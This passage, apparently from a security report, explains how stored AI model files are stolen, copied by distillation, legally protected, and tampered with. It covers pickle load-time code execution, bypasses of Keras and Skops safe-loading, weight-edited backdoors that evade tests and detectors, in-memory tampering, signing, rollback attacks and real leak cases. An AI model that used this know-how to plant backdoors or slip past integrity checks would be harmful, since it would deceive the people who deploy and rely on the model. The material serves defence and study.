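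That ranking holds only for a thief who can train models. Using a stolen recipe requires computing, data and engineers, though a thief without them might sell it to someone who has them. Anyone with a single accelerator can use the note-taking company's file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek as evidence that good techniques can make up for a shortage of hardware, since its models matched leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the computing and budget. But DeepSeek's hardware is estimated to have cost $500 million, so even a thrifty developer probably needs a great deal of it.

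Know-how is also harder to protect. A company can list the places where it keeps a 16 GB file, and a thief has to move 16 GB to steal it. An insight may be only a few sentences long, and it is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Participants in RAND's expert workshop said that even a very important insight could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Permissions on model files don't prevent such leaks, but they are still the place to start, because the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. RAND's scheme for protecting insights therefore begins with suitable protection for the weights and adds further measures.

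Most organisations have few, if any, secret techniques to lose. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a published model with published methods has only its data and the model made from that data to protect.

### How fast the value falls

A stolen model keeps its advantage over free models only until they catch up. If the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three months, someone who copied a leading model on its release day would have something better than the free alternatives for those three months, minus setup time. A thief who took the model before its release would also have the advantage during the time left until release.

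The cost of making an equivalent model falls as well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, which is three halvings in two years, and with no change in the price of computing, a final training run that cost DeepSeek $5.6 million at the end of 2024 would cost about $700,000 at the end of 2026. The rate since 2023 may be quite different, but stealing a given model will almost certainly save a thief less as time passes.

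PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note written before the developer of the Claude models went public, puts the half-life of benchmark leads at six to twelve months. It attributes the company's lasting advantage to Claude Code, a programming tool with $2.5 billion in annual recurring revenue that customers have built deeply into their own systems. A thief who took Claude's weights would get none of those customers. Even so, Anthropic's S-1, the disclosure to prospective investors that US law requires before a public share sale, lists cyber threats among the company's China-related risks, according to Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026).

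These figures describe the value of being ahead, and some thieves don't need to be ahead. A model that can help someone write malicious software can still do so after a better one appears, and patients' details in the weights do not go out of date in three months. A lead on general tests is also a poor guide to how long a specialised model will stay ahead. No free model has been trained on the note-taking company's 6,000 corrected notes. The company's lead may last for years or vanish with the next release, and it will find out only by testing.

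If a model's only worth is commercial, strict limits on reading its file matter most in the months around its release, and the company can relax them later, as the model loses value. It should keep the limits on writing to the file for as long as anyone uses the model.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor may be able to copy a model's behavior without its file. In distillation, someone sends a model many inputs, collects the answers and trains a second model to imitate them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make a small one that behaves like a large one, but they object when outsiders do it.

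For a narrow product, distillation can recover much of what the developer paid for. A rival of the note-taking company could buy a subscription, run 6,000 of its own recorded consultations through the service and keep the notes. Those notes would substitute for the labelling that cost $120,000, and the rival could train on them for $288 a run. They would include the original model's mistakes, which no clinician would have corrected. Warden doubts that distillation works as well as people expect, and observes that such copies always seem to be worse than the original.

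Anthropic's main published objection is about safety. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that a model copied in this way is unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using the original to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The company also has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models. The safety argument applies at least as strongly to stolen weights, because a thief can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

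Distillation makes the file less critical, but more so for narrow models than for broad ones. Six thousand answers may cover most of what a note-taking model does but almost nothing of what a general model does. To imitate all of a general model, someone would need an enormous number of answers and a capable model of their own to train. Distillation also exposes the imitator, who has to open accounts, pay for them and send every query through the owner's service. Copying the file takes one successful login and yields the exact model.

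*You Can't Keep a Secret That Answers Questions*, a post on the security blog Lockman Cyber, offers some reassurance that distillation doesn't copy a reliable service or the months of work spent fitting a model into a customer's systems. This is fair, but stealing the weights doesn't copy those things either, so neither kind of copying is a disaster for a company whose advantage lies mostly in them.

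### Access control and trade secrets

Trade-secret law is the most natural legal protection for a private model, and it depends on access control. In the United States, information counts as a trade secret only if it has economic value because other people do not know it and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. EU and British law impose a similar condition. A company that leaves its model in a publicly accessible storage bucket may therefore have no trade secret to protect. Permission lists, access logs and confidentiality agreements protect the file and provide evidence that the owner would need in court.

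The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, shows how an American jury applied the test. Ding took documents about computing systems, not model weights. Prosecutors said he copied thousands of internal documents into the notes app on his computer and uploaded them as PDFs over about 18 months ending in April 2023, while he was preparing to start an AI company in China. The trial concerned 105 of these documents, most of which described how Google designs and connects its AI chips.

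The Google engineer's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable care of them. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents, some had no confidentiality notice, and patents had already made part of the content public. The US Department of Justice's indictment, however, cited security guards, cameras at most entrances and badges for entering buildings. Google also made every employee sign a contract to keep confidential information secret and retain no copies on leaving. The law firm Fisher Phillips describes the legal standard as "basic, good-faith measures" in *Google Engineer Who Stole AI Trade Secrets Gets Guilty Verdict*.

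In January 2026 the jury took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that in August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions, ruling that prosecutors had not produced enough evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, but the theft convictions stood. Chhabria had already found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his new company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

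On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the fine, which is $2,500 in Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) and $25,000 in Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

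The verdict suggests that "reasonable" is a fairly low bar, since a document that 160,000 people can open may still count as reasonably protected. A small company should be careful about relying on that, because the jury considered Google's contracts, guards and badges together, and the appeal could still change the result. A firm that let all its staff download a model, with no contract and no log, would have much less to show a court.

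Ding's sentence also shows how little a developer may recover through the law. Prosecutors' experts said the documents would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years and millions of dollars. The restitution would not quite cover the cost of building the hypothetical note-taking model. Trade secret protection also generally ends once the information becomes public, so a developer whose model leaks to a download site, as early models from Meta and the French company Mistral did, can lose that protection as well as control of the file.

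Another gap in trade-secret law for companies that ship models inside products is that the United States allows reverse engineering, which means taking apart something obtained lawfully to learn how it works. A hospital that extracted the model from its own tablets might try to defend itself on that basis. Warden suggests encrypting the model inside the app. He admits this would not stop a determined attacker, but together with licence terms that forbid extraction, it helps to show that the company was trying to keep the model secret.

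### Copyright and contracts

Copyright would be a useful second claim because it does not depend on secrecy, but it may not cover model weights. Warden calls copying a model file "a clear copyright violation", though he says he is not a lawyer. US copyright protects only works with a human author, and an automatic calculation, rather than a person, sets the billions of numbers in a weights file. A developer could argue that people shaped every number by selecting the examples, designing the network and setting the terms of the training. The claim is stronger for the loading code if a person wrote it, but a thief can easily replace that code.

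A developer would have even more trouble using copyright against distillation. *License to Distill*, an analysis of Anthropic's options by the investment firm Variant, concludes that such a suit would probably fail. Most of the training data belongs to other people. A developer might claim copyright in its selection and arrangement of that data, but the model's answers do not reveal which works the developer chose or how it organised them. Even with a valid copyright, the developer would face the argument that training a new model on the answers is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying for new purposes.

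Anthropic supports "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with distillation in a statement on open-weight models. For now, the main commercial tool is the contract. Warden recommends terms of use that forbid customers from training their own models on a service's answers, and says that all the commercial speech-recognition services he knows of have them. Such terms bind only the customers who accept them, so the note-taking company has a claim against a hospital that breaks its licence, but not against an intruder, and probably not against a stranger who finds the hospital's copy online.

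## What someone can do by changing a model file, and how changes are caught

Read access is enough to steal a model, but write access allows other kinds of harm. An attacker can add code that runs on any machine that loads the file, alter the weights so that the model behaves differently, replace the file, or delete it. A safer file format protects against added code but not against altered weights, and backups help with an altered model only if somebody notices the change.

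### Code that runs when a model loads

Saving a model turns a structure in memory into a string of bytes, and loading it rebuilds that structure. PyTorch based its usual way of saving models on pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding the structure. Loading the file carries out those instructions, which can call almost any Python function on the machine.

The code runs with the permissions of the program that loads the model, so an attacker who can write to one file can gain read access to much more. Suppose an attacker takes over the service identity that publishes the note-taking company's new model versions. That identity can write to the model bucket but not read from it. If the attacker publishes a file with added code, the next inference server to load it runs that code under the server's identity, which can read both the model and the consultations that hospitals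 send in.

Embrace The Red's tester altered the model file of Husky AI, his husky classifier, as a harmless demonstration. Loading the file printed a message, fetched a picture from a remote server and sent that server the machine's name. Rapid7, a security company, found criminals exploiting the same weakness with pickle-based model files on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. They used the files to install malware that gives them remote control of a machine.

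Other formats restrict what a file can do when it loads. The table includes Keras, a toolkit for building neural networks; Skops, a library for saving models made with scikit-learn (a toolkit for simpler models such as fraud scorers); and ONNX, a format that many toolkits share.

| Format | What the file holds | Can loading or running it execute an attacker's code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Yes, by design |
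| TensorFlow SavedModel | A program of calculations, with weights | Yes, by design |
| Keras archive, Skops | A description of the model, with weights | Only if the loader's checks fail |
| ONNX | Operations from a fixed list, with weights | Unlikely |
| Safetensors | Weights and a short header | No, but the model's design must come from elsewhere |

A TensorFlow SavedModel can read or overwrite private files on the machine running it, which surprises people because the model contains no Python. *Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023), from the security company HiddenLayer, demonstrated both attacks. Google replied that the problem was not severe enough to track as a security bug and advised users to run untrusted models in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little access to anything else. TensorFlow's documentation already described its models as programs. *Spark ML Model Security*,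 the official guidance for the widely used data-processing system Apache Spark, takes the same position and recommends restricting a model's access to files, networks and passwords.

The safetensors format stores a model's weights as a table of numbers with no executable instructions, but an attacker can still change the numbers. The user also needs code that arranges the numbers into a working model, and if that code comes from an untrusted source, it could be malicious. The loading option "trust_remote_code", for example, allows such code to run whatever format the weights are in.

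The safer format, safetensors, has not replaced pickle either. *PickleBall* (2025) found that monthly downloads of pickle models were still increasing. Developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle file in the repository, and repositories holding both formats had 1.70 billion downloads a month. An organisation that wants only safetensors therefore has to make its loading software reject every other format.

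Defenders can also use code that runs when a model file is loaded. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes decoy models, which are pickle files that work normally but silently send an alert when someone loads them. A security team puts one where no authorised user has reason to look. The alert won't get out if a thief loads the decoy on a machine with no internet connection, but the decoy costs little and needs no upkeep.

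### Settings that promise safety

Some toolkits can load a complete model, including its design, in a way that is meant to prevent harmful code from running. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. They reviewed the official documentation of five toolkits and five model-sharing sites, then chose Keras, which has a setting called "safe_mode", and Skops, the two toolkits that combined complete models with explicit security claims. They read the source code of both by hand and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run any code its creator chose.

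Both toolkits store a model's design as JSON, a plain-text format that cannot run anything. The flaws arose because the loader has to turn that text back into working Python objects, and the text can refer to dangerous ones. Keras accepted an ordinary Python function as a network layer. After the developers restricted loading to trusted modules, the researchers found functions inside those modules that could switch safe mode off. With an older file format, Keras ignored the safe-mode setting without warning. Skops had users approve unfamiliar components, but in two cases it displayed one name and used another. A Skops feature for writing model documentation also switched to an unsafe loader without notifying the user.

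Google's security team declined to fix the problem with the older Keras format. It told the researchers that it did not consider safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary, and that "models are code". The Keras developers disagreed and fixed the problem. All six flaws now have fixes, but these protect only people who update. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras versions from 2023 were still getting more downloads than most newer ones.

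The researchers also uploaded their six test files to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded models and displays the most severe result. It labelled three of the files "Unsafe", never finished checking one, and labelled the other two "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the Skops format. It also labelled a harmless Keras model with a custom layer "Unsafe". False alarms like this make it hard to interpret large totals such as the 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues that the security firm Protect AI had reported on the site by April 2025.

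Scanners are still worth running. ModelScan, a free one, found the code that Embrace The Red's tester had added to Husky AI. But attackers can study scanners too. *Sign Your Weights* (2026), a tianpan.co blog post on model security, counts seven flaws disclosed during 2025 that let files get past PickleScan, one of the tools Hugging Face uses.

The study ended with a survey of how people judge these protections. Sixty-two people answered, and Digregorio and colleagues analysed the responses of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. The researchers did not tell participants that the survey was about security. Participants saw short scripts that loaded a model from someone else and rated their comfort from 1 to 10.

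| Setting | Comfort when off | Comfort when on | Worried about hidden code when off | Worried when on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras "safe_mode" | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch "weights_only" | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

Some of this extra comfort is justified, since both settings block simple attacks, but some is misplaced. With safe mode on, 45 of the 53 participants did not worry about hidden code, although the researchers had found three ways around the setting. Four of the nine security specialists still worried, compared with four of the other 44 participants. The setting's name probably also affects how safe people feel. PyTorch's setting, which does not have "safe" in its name, reassured people less even though it is arguably stricter. Thirty-nine of the 53 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a site with a built-in scanner. The sample was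 small and recruited partly through social media, so these figures are only a rough guide.

### Changed weights

An attacker who cannot or does not want to add code can instead change the numbers in the model file. The crudest changes affect every answer. Embrace The Red's tester changed one number near Husky AI's output, and the husky score for a picture of something else rose from less than 0.1% to 86%. Anyone using the model would soon notice that it labeled everything a husky.

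A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. The tester next tried a backdoor triggered by a purple dot in the corner of a picture. After a little extra training, the model labelled pictures of other subjects as huskies if they had the dot. He then replaced the original file with the altered one, and the website began using it when it next restarted.

This backdoor was easy to catch because the model's accuracy on 1,316 test pictures fell from the mid-80s to 71%. The tester had assumed that the attacker had no access to the original training or test pictures and so could not check for side effects. He recommended regularly running the same tests against the live service, which would have revealed the drop in accuracy.

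More careful edits barely change test scores. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), an inexpensive language model designed backdoors for three small open-weight models by editing their weights, without training. The backdoors worked 99.2% of the time on the kind of text they were designed for and 97.6% of the time on other text. Multiple-choice scores changed by 0.07 percentage points, and no score for generated text changed by more than 1.7 points, which is within normal variation. The models had between 0.8 and 3 billion parameters, so these results may not hold for the largest ones.

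Ordinary tests miss such backdoors mainly because the tests do not contain the trigger. Suppose someone alters the note-taking model to leave out allergies whenever a consultation mentions a particular brand of inhaler. If none of the company's 1,000 test consultations mentions that brand, the altered model can score as well as the original. An edit can also have side effects that a single accuracy figure does not show. If the edited model misclassifies 30 negative reviews it used to get right, but correctly classifies 30 positive ones it used to get wrong, its accuracy does not change. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* found opposing shifts like these and recommends reporting errors separately for each category.

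### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Several papers from November 2026 show that it is now possible, in limited cases, to tell from a model's weights whether it is malicious. In July of that year, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, had said on the foundation's podcast, *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), that nobody could do this.

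*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes a way to plant backdoors in parts of a model that are normally inactive, and two ways to detect them without a clean copy for comparison. One uses a language model to examine the suspect file, and the other uses a simple statistical tool to look for patterns that this kind of edit leaves. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a calculation that identifies one of the words or word fragments in the trigger without running the model. But when Khilar simulated attackers who knew about the method and adjusted the weights to avoid it, the method recovered none of 16 triggers, and the backdoors were no less effective.

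In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tried a method that resembles code review. A script compared a fine-tuned model with the original and wrote a one-page summary of the words most affected. A language model then read the summary and a description of what the tuning was supposed to do. The method could find backdoors that made generated code send web requests to the wrong address. However, Bulut could not show that it did better than a short set of fixed rules, and it found no backdoors in adapters.

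These methods are useful for a model from an unknown source when no better check is available. An organisation checking its own model has an easier task because it only needs to detect whether the file differs from the one it approved, and does not have to recognise a backdoor.

### Replacement and deletion

Replacing a file takes less skill than editing its weights. An attacker can replace the approved model with a worse one, or swap the tokeniser so that the model receives garbled input. On the OpenSSF podcast, Maruseac mentioned interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by tampering with a checkpoint. Training restarted from the altered file, and the finished model had poor accuracy. Such sabotage is easy to mistake for an ordinary training problem.

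The cost of a deletion depends on what else survives. If the note-taking company lost its model but kept the 6,000 corrected notes and the final settings, it could train a replacement for $288 and would then need to test it again. If it lost the notes and settings too, it would have to spend most of the original $257,000 again. Cloud storage can keep earlier versions of a file after someone overwrites or deletes it, but this helps only if the attacker's account cannot delete those versions too.

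### From hash to refusal

The standard defence against changes is to record a hash of the approved file and check every copy against it. A hash is a short number calculated from the whole contents of a file. SHA-256, the usual method, gives 256 bits whether the file is a 4 MB fraud model or 1.4 TB of Kimi K3. Changing one weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build another file with the same hash.

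Embrace The Red's tester stored the hash of Husky AI's model in a separate file, and the web server would not start if the model did not match it. An attacker then had to change both files, but someone with write access to both could replace the stored hash with that of the altered model. A digital signature prevents this. The signer uses a private key to create a signature that fits only one hash, and the matching public key lets anyone check the signature but not make a new one.

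For the note-taking company the full procedure would be as follows.

1. When training ends, a program hashes every file in the model's folder and writes the results in a list called a manifest.
2. Whoever has the authority to approve releases signs the manifest with the private key.
3. The program stores the signature beside the model. The signature does not have to be secret, because altering it only makes it invalid.
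4. Before loading the model, each inference server checks that the signature comes from an approved signer, hashes its own copy of the files and compares the results with the manifest.
5. If anything differs, the server refuses to load the model and sends an alert.

The manifest matters because a model includes settings and a tokeniser as well as weights. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that signing each file separately makes it easier for the files to become mismatched. One signature over the whole manifest ties the right files together. The server can also reject any file not listed in the manifest, such as a leftover pickle file.

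The server's copy of the public key needs as much protection as the model. If the key is stored in the same bucket as the model, an attacker can replace the model, the signature and the key together, and the check will succeed. The server should read the key from its own configuration, which the accounts that publish models cannot change.

CoSAI recommends checking a model as close as possible to the moment of use. If the company checked the model only when it entered the bucket, it would miss later changes to the local copies on its twenty servers. But frequent checks take time. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) say in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that hashing a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes. One processor core hashing 500 MB a second would need 32 seconds for the note-taking model and 47 minutes for Kimi K3. Because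 the manifest lists files separately, 16 cores could hash Kimi K3's files in parallel and finish in about three minutes, if the disk could keep up.

Organisations are most tempted to relax the rule that a server must refuse to load a model that fails its signature check. A server that logs a warning and loads the model anyway gives no protection until somebody reads the log. The server must also refuse a model with no signature, or an attacker could get past the check by deleting the signature. However, refusal lets anyone who can damage the file stop the service from starting. For a hospital, the sensible fallback is the previous approved version, checked in the same way.

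### Who signs models now

Most current model signing uses the OpenSSF Model Signing specification. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes putting a manifest and signature in one separate file, which works with any model format and leaves the model unchanged. Organisations can sign with keys and certificates they already have, or use Sigstore, a service that lets them sign without long-lived keys. With Sigstore, the signer logs in to an existing account, and the service issues a short-lived certificate and records the signing in a log.

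The chip maker NVIDIA has used the specification since March 2025 to sign all its own models in its NGC catalogue, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Customers can check a download with a free tool and NVIDIA's public certificate. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a test of automatic signing on Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site. Kaggle signed each model during upload under the uploader's identity, and limited who could sign on behalf of an organisation. IBM signs its Granite models, but its *Signature verification* describes the feature as experimental. Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, a version of the same signing tool, is a "tech preview".

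Checking signatures therefore lags well behind signing models. On the podcast in July 2026, Maruseac said that PyTorch and similar toolkits might in the future refuse a model with a bad signature. He also named Ollama, which downloads models automatically and runs them, as a tool that could add support. Until these tools check signatures, a company that downloads a signed model gains nothing from the signature unless it runs the check itself or writes software that does.

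### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature proves who approved a file and that the file has not changed since, not that the model is safe. CoSAI accepts that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. If an insider adds a backdoor before the company signs the model, the backdoored file will have a valid signature. CoSAI therefore advises signing as soon as training ends and again at publication, which leaves less time for tampering. The signed record can also list the data and earlier models used to make the new one. The list is reliable only if the signer is honest, but investigators can use it to decide where to look if any of that data or any of those models turns out to be malicious.

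Many people run a compressed version of a published model, often made by somebody else, and the developer's signature does not cover it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models in GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. None recorded enough detail for an outsider to repeat the compression and check that it produced exactly the same file, which would show that nobody had slipped in a change.

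Whoever compresses a model can sign the result, but Liu and Tsai point out that a signature shows only where the file came from, so a dishonest publisher can also sign a backdoored copy. Repeating the compression and comparing the files looks like a workable check. In a closer trial with four repositories, after working out two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. For the note-taking company, the practical answer is to make the 4-bit tablet version in the same controlled process as the full model and sign both.

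An attacker who steals the signing key can sign an altered model, and every server will accept it. The company can keep the key in a hardware device that signs without revealing it; version 1.1 of the OpenSSF tools added support for such devices. Sigstore does not use a long-lived key that could be stolen, but an intruder who takes over the signer's account may be able to sign as that person. The company can watch Sigstore's log for signatures it did not make. After a key is stolen, the company has to configure its servers to stop trusting it. Independent timestamps on older signatures make this less disruptive, because they show which models the company signed before the theft.

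An attacker may not need a signing key. The mailing-list discussion *Best practices for signature verifcation* (2026) describes the rollback attack, in which someone puts back an older file whose signature is still valid. Suppose version 2 of the note-taking model sometimes confused milligrams with micrograms and version 3 fixed this. Someone with write access could restore version 2, and it would pass the servers' signature check.

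To prevent this, a server has to check that a version is current as well as genuine. The company can publish a short signed statement naming the current version, with an expiry date so that an attacker cannot reuse an old statement for long. Servers can also store the highest release number they have received and reject anything lower. If a new version is faulty, the company can safely return to an older one by approving it again under a new release number.

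### Changes after the check

All of these checks examine a file, but the model that answers users is a copy in memory. An attacker may be able to swap the file after the server hashes it and before the server loads it. Hashing the same bytes that go into memory, instead of reading the file twice, removes most of that opportunity. Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing on the accelerator that runs the model, which is also faster. However, full protection from tampering depended on Intel hardware features that were not yet available when they wrote.

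An attacker can also change the weights while the model is running. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) loaded a small language model together with a malicious software library. The library altered the weights in the accelerator's memory, and the model began giving a false answer to a question about the Moon landing. The file on disk stayed the same, so its signature would still have been valid. Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells a product for detecting such changes. Their attack was a laboratory demonstration. A real attacker would first need to get the library onto the server, and anyone with that much access could probably do plenty of other damage.

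A rarer method, the Rowhammer attack, needs no malicious library. A program reads certain parts of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring parts flip. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), earlier attempts to plant backdoors this way were unreliable because each chip also produces unplanned flips, which can spoil the backdoor or wreck the model. The paper looks for ways to design a backdoor to suit the weaknesses of a particular chip.

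Regular tests of the live service can reveal crude changes in memory, but they will miss a careful backdoor for the same reason they miss one in a file. Restarting the server from a checked file restores the original weights. But if a malicious library changed the weights, it will change them again after the restart, so the company needs to check the server's software as strictly as the model.

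## How stored models have been exposed and leaked

In the known cases, outsiders rarely needed any knowledge of AI to reach a stored model file. Owners left storage open, engineers left passwords where strangers could find them, programs had more permissions than they needed, and people who had legitimately received a model passed it on.

Some of the cases are stronger evidence of harm than others. In an attack, an intruder got in without permission. In a leak, someone with access gave away a model or a password, deliberately or by mistake. In a test, security researchers showed what an intruder could have done, which does not mean that anyone did it.

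### Storage left open

A container registry is a server that stores container images, which often include a model's weights. In *Silent Sabotage*, Oliveira and Fiser scanned the public internet and found 8,817 registries that required no password, though their owners had meant to keep them private. About 70% of these (6,259) also appeared to accept uploads, so a stranger could have replaced the images as well as copied them. Their employer, the security company Trend Micro, says the total is double the number observed in 2023.

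The researchers examined 3,579 registries more closely and found 480 AI-related images, from which they extracted 1,453 different models. Some of the images belonged to companies that sell software to cities for recognising faces and spotting traffic violations. A 2023 study had found no AI-related images, but it covered only registries hosted by cloud providers, so part of the increase may come from the wider search.

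Oliveira and Fiser inferred from the servers' replies that the servers would accept uploads, but did not upload anything. An independent researcher whose results they cite put harmless images into 3,719 of 4,569 open registries (81%), so the 70% figure is plausible. Oliveira and Fiser then built a mock-up in which they downloaded an image, altered the model inside it and put it back. Trend Micro later described its case study as based on a real-world attack, but the research describes only this simulation, and the pair believed they had found the problem before any attacker used it.

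MLflow, a free program that many teams use to track training runs and store the resulting models, had a similar weakness by design. Protect AI, a company that sells AI security products, reported in *Hacking AI* (2023) that an MLflow server had no login by default and no built-in way to add one. Anyone who could reach the server could open a training run in a web browser, click on the model and download it. Protect AI also released a tool that downloaded everything on a server at once. It argued that a company firewall was not enough protection, because one successful phishing email could get an attacker inside. This too was a demonstration by researchers, with no named victim.

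MLflow version 2.5, released in July 2023, added user accounts and permissions for individual models. Administrators had to turn the feature on, so a team that upgraded without changing its settings was as exposed as before. Even with the feature on, the default setting let every logged-in user read every model.

Truth in IT's *Inside the Trend Micro AI Security Report* says that the number of AI-related servers researchers could reach without logging in grew from roughly 3,000 to more than 10,000. This broader count includes inference servers, many of which answer queries but do not provide the model file, so it is better evidence of careless set-up than of how many models a stranger could copy.

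### Passwords and keys in plain sight

A password protects stored models only while it stays secret. The security company Wiz searched for leaked credentials belonging to firms on the AI 50, *Forbes* magazine's list of promising AI companies. Of those with a presence on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, 65% had leaked secrets such as passwords and access keys, SecurityWeek reported. One unnamed company had exposed a Hugging Face token, a string of characters that works like a password for a program. The token gave access to about 1,000 private models, according to TechRepublic's *AI Giants Accidentally Leaking Secrets on GitHub*. Another firm leaked credentials even though it had only 14 members and no public code repositories.

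These were leaks. Wiz found them, which shows that others could have, but not that a thief took any of the thousand models.

Testers at IBM's X-Force Red, a team that organisations hire to attack their systems, have reached models using credentials found in equally ordinary places. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes scenarios from this work that start with Amazon cloud keys in a public code repository, or with an access token on a company's shared drive. In another, the testers began with a phishing email, gained control of the company's internal accounts and moved to a data scientist's workstation, where they found a login for Azure ML, Microsoft's platform for building models. A notebook on the platform (a document that mixes code with notes and results) contained the username and password for an MLflow server in plain text. The testers logged in and downloaded a model. The server's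 login did not protect it because the password was stored in a file that the training code needed.

### Permissions broader than the job

What an intruder can do with a stolen login depends on its permissions. Hawkins lists the minimum permissions the testers needed on SageMaker, Amazon's platform for training and running models, and on S3, the storage service where SageMaker keeps the files.

| What the testers did | Permission in SageMaker | Permission in S3 |
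|---|---|---|
| Copied a registered model | Read | Read |
| Replaced a registered model | Read | Read and write |
| Took over a notebook machine | Full | No separate permission |

The model registry only points to a file in S3, so replacing a model did not require permission to change the registry. The testers left the registry entry alone and replaced the original file with a malicious pickle file. When the platform deployed the "approved" model, the file gave them control of the machine running it.

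The permissions in the table come from ready-made sets that Amazon supplies. The S3 sets apply to every bucket in an account, so an analyst who is given one to fetch a spreadsheet can also fetch the models. These were researchers' tests, and they exposed no flaw for Amazon to fix, because the platform did what the stolen credentials allowed. Only the customer could narrow the permissions attached to those credentials.

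*Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* describes similar thefts that Hawkins and Thompson carried out on Azure ML and on Vertex AI, Google's equivalent. With an engineer's stolen token, they could take any model that the engineer could open, so giving each engineer access to only a few models limits what a thief can take with one token. They also published their tool, MLOKit, so that defenders could rehearse the attacks.

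Sometimes the platform itself grants too much. Palo Alto Networks' *ModeLeak* describes two such flaws in Vertex AI, which the company's researchers found by attacking a project they had set up for the purpose. (A project is Google's unit for grouping one customer's data, programs and permissions.)

One flaw concerned custom training jobs, which let customers run their own code on Google's machines. To exploit it, the researchers needed only permission to create such a job. The job ran under a service identity supplied by Google, rather than with the permissions of the person who started it. By default, that identity could read, write, create and delete every storage bucket in the project, and read every table in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Someone allowed only to start training jobs could therefore have copied the data in the buckets and tables, and destroyed the data in the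 buckets.

The other flaw could be exploited with a malicious model, which an employee might unknowingly download from a public site and deploy. The researchers built one that gave them control of the machine it ran on. The machine's service identity had read-only access, but that access covered the files of every model deployed in the project. The researchers copied them all, including the adapters of fine-tuned language models. Google had disabled the export button for those models in its control panel, but the service identity could still copy the adapters from their storage buckets.

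Google has since fixed both flaws. The researchers were running a test and took models only from their own project. Palo Alto Networks still advises customers to let very few people deploy models in a project that contains sensitive ones, because permission to deploy looked harmless but gave access to everything else.

Holmes reports in *Hugging Face Confronts a New Security Flaw; Creators Share Their AI Skepticism* that researchers at Wiz uploaded a language model containing malicious code to Hugging Face and were then able to run commands on its servers. The flaw let them read and edit other customers' private models. This was again a test, but no permissions those customers set on their own accounts would have prevented the access.

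### Recipients who passed a model on

The two best-known losses of complete models involved no break-in. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Everyone who downloads a file through BitTorrent also passes it on to others. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not recall the copies people already had.

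A Mistral model leaked in much the same way in January 2024. An anonymous account uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers resembled Mistral's. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model, which Mistral had made by further training Meta's open-weight Llama 2. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps a developer recognise its own model, which may have helped to trace the leak but did not prevent it. The damage was probably small, since the model was old and Mensch reacted with good humour, suggesting that the uploader might credit Mistral.

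In both leaks, the companies had chosen to hand out the file, as the note-taking company does when it puts its model on a hospital's tablets.

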